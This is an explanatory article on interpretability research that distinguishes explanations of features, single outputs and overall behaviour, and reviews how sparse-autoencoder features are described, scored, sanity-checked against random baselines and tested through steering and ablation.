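# Levels of understanding in interpretability: features, single outputs and overall behaviour

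## What it means to understand a feature, a single output or overall behaviour

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. A neural network computes its outputs using many numbers, called weights, that it learns from data rather than getting from a programmer. Developers can read every weight in a network they trained and still be unable to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

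Researchers make claims about networks at three levels. For a feature, they say what some internal part of the network represents. For a single output, they say what the model will produce for one input and why. For overall behaviour, they say how often the model does something, such as making a certain mistake, across all the inputs it is likely to receive.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that should refuse to help with fraud. One researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a request involves fraud. Another traces why the chatbot wrote a phishing email for one customer. The company wants to know how many such emails the chatbot will write per million requests. Both researchers could succeed completely without answering the company's question. Researchers don't yet know whether explanations of individual inputs can be combined to show how a system behaves overall,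 and much of interpretability's value for safety depends on the answer.

### Features and how researchers look for them

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The activations for one token at one layer form a long list, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

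Single neurons, the individual entries in such a list, are often hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several concepts that have no visible connection. This is called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons.

Researchers look for features, which need not correspond to individual neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and plays a causal part in how the model expresses it. The structure is usually a direction, and the feature's strength is how far the activations extend in that direction. The survey warns that many features found by current tools may not meet the causal requirement.

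A widely used tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Its first half turns the activation list h into a much longer list of feature strengths z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds h by adding up fixed directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ:

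h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|), that pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The SAE does not label its features, so a person or another model has to read the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a description, which then needs scoring against other texts.

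The dictionary of features also depends partly on the SAE that produced it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. Two SAEs trained separately on the same activations may learn different individual features, even where the broader subspaces those features occupy agree.

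Finding information in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues take an example from human vision: researchers can read the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. To test for use, researchers intervene, which means that they change an activation and observe the effect on the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching swaps in the value the component had on some other input. For a component S and an input x, the effect is

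effect(S, x) = M(model on x) − M(model on x with S replaced)

where M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model favours the correct next word.

A clear effect shows that the component matters on that input, but not what it does. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once because the silencing disturbs other regions downstream, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues also describe how, after researchers ablate attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in a language model, later parts of the network partly compensate, by amounts that vary from input to input. An ablation can therefore understate a component's normal role, and the result on one input is weak evidence about other inputs.

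### Single outputs

An instance is one particular input together with the model's output on it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, formally defines an explanation of an instance with input x and output f(x) as a simpler function g that a person can interpret. The definition doesn't specify how far an input can be from x before g stops resembling f, which is the important part for anyone who wants to predict the model's outputs.

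An explanation in terms of a model's internals is often a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues separate circuits for one prompt from circuits for a task. To find a task circuit, researchers average effect(S, x) over a set of prompts that exercise the task. Averaging removes noise peculiar to single examples, but it can also hide a component's effects. A component that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero.

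Neither sort of circuit explains the model in general. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, and it should predict new examples as well as account for old ones. Explaining why a model produced a single output therefore also involves predicting what it would do with other inputs. Someone who knows why the chatbot wrote the phishing email should be able to name other requests that would have the same result, and experimenters can test those predictions.

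Language models complicate the idea of a single output because they usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a phishing email another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore assign each request an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. This probability can be small without being zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing its most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An accurate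 explanation of a single refusal would have missed nearly all of these harmful answers.

### Overall behaviour

Let s(x) be a score for the model's behaviour on input x: 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. (Where outputs are random, s(x) can be the probability of failure instead.) Overall behaviour, or aggregate behaviour, is then the expectation of the score,

A = E[s(x)], with x drawn from a distribution D

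which for a 0/1 score is the failure rate. D is part of the claim. The same model can have one failure rate on customer emails and another on requests from people trying to break it. The ordinary way to estimate A is to run the model on a sample from D and count; a newer line of work tries to deduce it from the weights.

Suppose that someone has an explanation good enough to predict, for each input, whether the model will fail. Call the prediction p(x), also 0 or 1, and let e be the fraction of inputs on which it disagrees with s(x). Then

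|E[p(x)] − E[s(x)]| ≤ E|p(x) − s(x)| = e

so the predicted failure rate is off by at most e. The gap is often smaller than e, because false alarms and missed failures cancel. On its face this is good news for anyone hoping to build up from single inputs: predict individual outputs well and the average comes almost free. The guarantee is worth little, though, when the thing being counted is rarer than the predictor's mistakes.

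Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000,000 requests, a rate of 0.01%. The prediction "it never fails" is right on 99.99% of requests, and its estimate of the failure rate is off by only 0.01 percentage points, as the bound guarantees, but it misses every failure. Now suppose a researcher finds a feature that activates on 300 requests, 90 of which are failures. The feature identifies 90 of the 100 failures (90% recall), and 90 of the 300 requests it flags are failures (30% precision). The table adds a third predictor, which flags 100 requests, none of which are failures.

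| Predictor | Requests flagged | Failures caught | Right on | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It never fails" | 0 | 0 of 100 | 99.99% | 0% |
| The feature | 300 | 90 of 100 | 99.978% | 0.03% |
| 100 wrong requests | 100 | 0 of 100 | 99.98% | 0.01% (correct) |

Of the predictors, only the feature helps someone trying to stop failures, even though it has the lowest accuracy and overstates the failure rate threefold when used to estimate it. The predictor that gives the exact rate cannot identify any of the requests that fail.

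We can correct the feature's count if we know its precision and recall, since 300 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 100. But measuring them requires finding and labelling a fair number of failures first, and precision changes with how common failures are. If failures became ten times rarer while the feature kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would catch about 9 failures among about 219 alarms, and its precision would fall to roughly 4%.

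Failures this rare are also easy to miss when testing on a sample. A random sample of 1,000 requests to this model would contain no failures about 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each query would produce one harmful output a day, on average, if it handled a million queries a day.

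Even "how often" can mean several things here. Jones and colleagues define behaviour frequency as the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If each of a million queries carries a one-in-a-million chance, the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 1% is zero, and the aggregate risk is about 63%. A developer could truthfully report either figure.

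### Marr's levels, and local and global explanations

Readers from cognitive science will know another set of three levels, proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices in some notation, perhaps decimal, and follows a procedure such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform the steps.

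Marr's levels are different kinds of description of one system. Feature, single output and overall behaviour differ in what a claim covers, so the two sets of levels don't match one-to-one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places SAEs and activation patching at Marr's implementation level, but adds that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks. We can make claims about overall behaviour at the computational level without looking inside the network. For example, the paper notes that language models learn by predicting the next token, so one would expect them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list and was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29. The experiment shows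 a pattern in overall behaviour without identifying a feature or tracing a single output.

The division into local and global explanations is closer to the three levels used here. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, and global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general. Local explanation matches the level of single outputs fairly well, but global explanation matches overall behaviour less closely. For example, a list of the patterns a loan model relies on is a global explanation, but it need not include how often the model wrongly rejects applicants.

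The textbook treatment *Scope of Interpretability* uses finer levels, including a separate one for parts of a model. It also shows why parts are hard to interpret alone. A linear model of house prices may give the number of rooms a negative weight, as if rooms made a house cheaper, because floor area is already in the model and buyers prefer fewer, larger rooms for a given area. To explain a group of predictions, the book suggests either treating the group as if it were the whole dataset and applying global methods, or explaining each prediction separately and then listing the explanations or aggregating them, a step that needs justification.

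### Testing an explanation

An explanation can be satisfying but wrong, and in 2017 interpretability researchers had no agreed way to tell when this was the case. Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized evaluation for relying largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed classifying tests by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

The most direct way to test an explanation is to have real people use it on the real task. If an explanation is for doctors, the experimenter checks whether doctors diagnose better with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. Because it is slow and needs experts, human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task instead. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Experiments on simulatability,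 the ability to predict a model from its explanations, derive from this design. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy for quality, such as how sparse an explanation is. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of model.

Barez and colleagues, nine years later, still find that many methods go without adequate comparison against simple baselines. For tests with people they define an explanation's utility as a difference:

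P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters a lot for rare failures. In the example above, a participant who has seen no explanation and always guesses "no failure" scores 99.99%, so even a perfect explanation can add only 0.01 percentage points on randomly drawn requests. To detect an explanation's value, an experimenter has to choose requests on which the model fails often enough that always guessing "no failure" scores much lower.

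Doshi-Velez and Kim did not settle which cheap proxies predict success on which real tasks. They imagined a large matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could then look for the factors that make a method suit a task. Filling each cell would take an experiment in a real application, which they conceded would be expensive.

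## How descriptions of single features are made and scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one layer of a language model can have more than 100,000 features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have one language model describe the features of another. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to describe individual neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to SAE features and added scoring methods that take less compute. Papers now use these scores to compare SAEs, so it matters what a high score is evidence of.

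### Writing a description

Researchers first run the network on a large body of text and record where each feature fires (has an activation above zero). A language model, the explainer, then uses some of the passages where a feature fires to write a short description of what they have in common. Finally, another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature fires in passages that the explainer was not given.

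*Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to the open model Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They estimated that describing a million features this way would cost $200.

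The choice of passages affects the description. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group that built this pipeline, gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, with high recall but low precision, because it also covers bus stops. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

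Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write narrow descriptions, which fit those passages well but weaker activations badly. An explainer shown passages from the whole range sometimes writes descriptions too broad to be useful. Researchers need to test a description on weaker activations to notice that it is too narrow, and on passages where the feature is silent to notice that it is too broad. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most studies with human raters miss descriptions that are too broad, because the raters judge only whether a description fits the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall alone.

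Descriptions can also be wordy. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) show a feature that fires on the number 54, which a standard explainer described in a whole sentence about years, times and numeric references. They had the explainer write in a small formal notation instead, with separate symbols for exact strings, forms of a word and categories of meaning. These descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one standard method. They scored about as well as ordinary descriptions, which suggests that much of the wording in ordinary descriptions adds nothing to the score.

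### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²]

Here aₜ is the true activation at token t, bₜ is the prediction, ā and b̄ are their averages, and the sums run over every token in the test passages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means they barely track the activations at all.

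Suppose that the test passages for the "stop" feature are "Don't stop now", "He won't stop" and "The bus stop closed", and that each of the ten words is one token. The feature's activation is 8 at the first "stop", 4 at the second and 0 everywhere else. From the description "the word stop", a scorer predicts 1 at all three stops and 0 elsewhere. The averages are 1.2 and 0.3, the top of the fraction comes to 8.4, and the two sums under the root come to 65.6 and 2.1. So

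r = 8.4 / √(65.6 × 2.1) ≈ 0.72

The table gives the same calculation for two other descriptions, and then again without the bus stop.

| Description | Simulation, all three passages | Simulation, first two passages | Detection, all three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

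Without the bus stop, the overly broad description gets the same score as the correct one. Bills and colleagues partly guarded against this by mixing the most strongly activating texts with random ones, a design called top-and-random. But EleutherAI pointed out that random text is a weak test of precision, because it seldom contains the near misses that would show that a description is too broad.

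The last column of the table is for detection, which Paulo and colleagues introduced. The scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones contain the feature. A common measure of success is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

A scorer that gives the same answer every time gets 0.5. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, with ten of the activating passages taken from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths.

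Paulo and colleagues also introduced fuzzing, in which some tokens in each passage are marked and the scorer decides whether they are instances of the description. For the "stop" feature, a correct item might mark "stop" in "Don't stop now", and an incorrect item might mark "now". A description that gets the tokens right but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so they recommend using both.

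Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The first results for neurons were poor. In its summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. One reason was that single neurons are often polysemantic. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions in activation space that were easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that SAE features score well above neurons.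 OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text, because it only records a correlation. It also warned that the description leaves out the neuron's effect on the model's output, which needs separate tests.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same GPT-4 descriptions. It counted a description as right only if the neuron fired on every text that referred to the described concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

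### Scoring without reading the description

In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise another worry about simulation. The scorer is a language model that nobody fully understands, so a high score might come from its skill at spotting patterns rather than from the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such patterns in the test items by scoring the items with simple rules that use neither the description nor the text.

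Chen's main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In an activating passage, the code that built the items marks every token with at least 0.3 of the passage's highest activation. In a non-activating passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so non-activating passages tend to have more marks. They had 3.6 on average, compared with 1.9 for activating passages.

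A rule can therefore answer "no" when a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs with the descriptions in front of them. (Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code.)

In this comparison, Chen gave the rule the value of n, which the code calculates from the feature's activations. A rule without n can still compare the passages within a run and answer "yes" to any with fewer marks than the run's maximum, and this rule reached 0.905. Chen found it after looking at the data, then ran it unchanged on 500 new features in a preregistered test, where it reached 0.902 against 0.844 for the stored scorers. On the 27 available runs from a second model, Gemma 2, the difference was too uncertain to tell which did better.

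Simulation tests also have shortcuts that don't use the feature's description. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's original data, each neuron's five most activating texts come first in the file. For 400 of those neurons, Chen predicted 1 throughout these five texts and 0 throughout the others. This gave a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations had averaged 0.160.

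The language models may not have used these shortcuts, and for fuzzing Chen has some evidence that one of them did not. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks on both kinds of passage followed the same distribution, the counting rule fell to chance, at 0.499, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B moved by only 0.001. Chen also does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Features ranked fairly similarly on the stored passages and on fresh ones, with a rank correlation of 0.732 over 49 features. This is only mildly reassuring, because when Chen deliberately planted a shortcut, the test for damaged rankings missed it in all 200 trials. The finding concerns the level of a score. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is not good evidence for a description on its own, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher on the same items.

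### How much the pipeline matters

A score could be free of shortcuts and still depend on arbitrary choices. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

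which is near 1 if each feature keeps its score from run to run and near 0 if a feature's score in one run says little about its score in the next. These were the values for Pythia-160M, a small language model:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
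| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did, on every measure and in both models tested. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's share was largest, at 11%, for detection on the larger model, Apertus-8B, where the source of the text accounted for 50%.

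Some of the variation between sources is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But van der Ben and colleagues found low agreement even between two collections of general web text, where such differences are a weaker explanation. They judged detection the most stable measure overall and fuzzing the least reliable, although Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings. Both findings can be true, because a measure can match people's judgements within one set-up and still shift when the description is reworded, as fuzzing did in the van der Ben study.

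Average scores vary much less between runs than the scores of individual features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and ran its detection-based description score five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The average over features was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two SAEs with single-run averages more than about 0.016 apart probably differ on this test. For individual features, Van der Ben and colleagues found that the ten with the best simulation or detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Selecting "the most interpretable features" from a single run for further study is therefore largely random.

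Chanin's audit also covered measures that do not use descriptions. Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, involve deleting the features most associated with a concept and checking the effect on classifiers. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse, so Chanin recommends dropping both. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets to test whether a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few features.

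The small differences that researchers usually want to detect were hard to find even with the better measures. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each, and could confidently distinguish the variants with only seven of 34 measures. The description score was not one of the seven. Chanin also checked several measures on artificial activations made from known features, but could not check the description score this way because artificial activations have no text to describe.

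### Do random features score just as well?

A stable score can also measure the wrong thing, because every version of a pipeline might contain the same shortcut. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses one test with artificial data and another with real activations to check whether good scores depend on finding real features.

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them, and some features were far more common than others, as happens in real networks. The researchers trained SAEs of four architectures on these activations, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

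1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where h is an activation and ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of it. To see whether an SAE had recovered a true feature, they found the closest direction in its dictionary and took the cosine of the angle between the two.

All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67–73% of the variance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations quite well without finding most of the true features. The artificial features fired independently, which real ones do not, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

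With real activations nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had less chance to learn. They used the models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions that rebuild the activation stay at their random starting values throughout training. In the frozen-encoder version, the random part is the one that decides when each feature fires. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The paper's headline comparison is:

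| Test | Baseline with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability (description score) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interpretability score is the accuracy of a detection test on 200 random features from each SAE. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

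The close matches in these results come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular component 0.6 times its length. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room to turn towards a real feature. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. Their explained variance was about 0.6, and they scored 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had description scores above 0.7.

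On sparse probing, though, even the fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70 at one sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by luck. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores were near chance in a control where each token got a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

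The features of a random network are easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about language, because the same word enters it as the same vector each time and random layers largely preserve that consistency. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to, using the entropy of its activity over tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random ones they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. "Fires on the word stop" can therefore be an accurate description of a feature in a random network. The fuzzing score correctly measures that accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether the network learned anything worth describing.

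Some measures do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) worked with the vision models CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs that people had already labelled. One collection has labels for details of birds, such as breast pattern, and the other has labels for objects in everyday scenes. For each label, their MATCHScore procedure looks for up to three features that between them fire on the images with that label.

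Their second measure, TAPAScore, tests the matched features on pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image model might change a bird's breast from plain to spotted and leave everything else alone. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

TAPAScore = average change in features for the added attribute − average change in features for the removed attribute

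where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and MATCHScore fell clearly as well. None of the three existing measures that Klotz and colleagues tried passed the same check reliably, and one of them gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

Tests with the edited images also showed that as TopK SAEs trained on bird images got larger, their features responded to the edits less reliably, even though they matched the labels better. The approach needs labelled concepts, so it can't assess a feature for something nobody has labelled. Its untrained SAE is also a weaker baseline than the partly trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used, which Klotz and colleagues did not try.

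### What a valid test must include

A description score needs at least three comparisons, because each of them catches an error that the others can miss. One is with shuffled descriptions: the scorer gets the description of some other feature, and the score should collapse. Another is with the best rule that ignores descriptions altogether. Chen combines the two into a condition for treating a score as evidence about a description:

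score with the real description > best explanation-free rule ≥ score with a shuffled description

Real descriptions can score well above shuffled ones. Chen ran simulation on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, using 64-token passages cut at random points so that the peak's position was not predictable. The average correlation between simulated and true activations was 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while always predicting a peak at the centre scored 0.003. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. A tougher baseline, which assigns every token the true average activation of its passage, scored 0.166, though it uses information no real scorer would have. Jev's lead over this baseline was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests Chen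 ran.

The third comparison is with random features, and it is still needed when a feature meets Chen's condition. A single-word feature in one of Heap and colleagues' random networks could easily meet that condition, since its description is accurate and another feature's description would not fit. To show that an SAE has found something the network learned, researchers need to run the same pipeline on a randomised network and on SAEs with frozen parts. They also need to repeat the random draws and include near misses like the bus stop among the non-activating passages.

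Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's MATCHScore from the trained one's, because larger dictionaries find more matches by chance. Many published scores would look different after a similar subtraction. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, an interpretability score of 0.90 is 0.03 higher than that of an SAE whose directions had to stay close to random ones, and that difference comes from a single run.

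## What a feature's description says about the model's output

The scores in the previous section measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires. They don't measure what the feature does to the model's output, so a description can score well and still be misleading about that effect.

In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Two of the features active on this prompt both fire on the word "green" in similar texts and directly promote green-related words, so anyone going by this evidence would describe both as "green". Yet suppressing one of them, Feature B, changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other, Feature A, left the answer the same.

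Feature A mattered for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the colour, the model answered 00FF00. Suppressing Feature A changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue. The description "green" is fairly accurate about when Feature A fires, but it would mislead anyone trying to work out why the model said that grass is green.

### Steering and ablation

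To test a feature's effect, researchers change its strength while the model is running. If a feature has strength z and direction d, setting its strength to α changes the activations h to

h′ = h + (α − z)d

and leaves the rest of h alone, including any part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Setting α to zero ablates the feature. Setting it far above z steers the model towards whatever the feature promotes, perhaps at a strength that never occurs in normal use.

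In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detecting a concept with steering towards it. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and tested each method at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text containing the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

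| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

A linear probe is a direction trained to separate texts with a concept from texts without it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on one group from the average on the other. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights.

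The probe was among the best at detection and almost the worst at steering. Likewise, in the two SAE rows, choosing the feature that best detected the concept, instead of the one with the matching description, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point to a possible reason: a direction that detects a signal well may also respond to other things. Suppose one activation holds c + n and another holds n, where c is the concept and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the text. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel n, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activations raises c by 2 but also lowers n by 1.

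The results of steering tests also depend on the steering strength. With every steering method that Wu and colleagues tested, stronger steering made the model's answers follow the instructions less well.

### Descriptions based on outputs

If the inputs that make a feature fire are an unreliable guide to its effect on the output, a description should draw on both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition, and promotes the idea of war when amplified. Neither observation is a good description alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

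They proposed two ways to describe a feature by its effects. VocabProj uses the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this step directly to the feature's direction v gives

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where W is the model's output matrix and LayerNorm rescales the direction as the model would. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature most promotes, and an explainer model writes a description from the top and bottom of the list. TokenChange instead amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

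Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and repeated this with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

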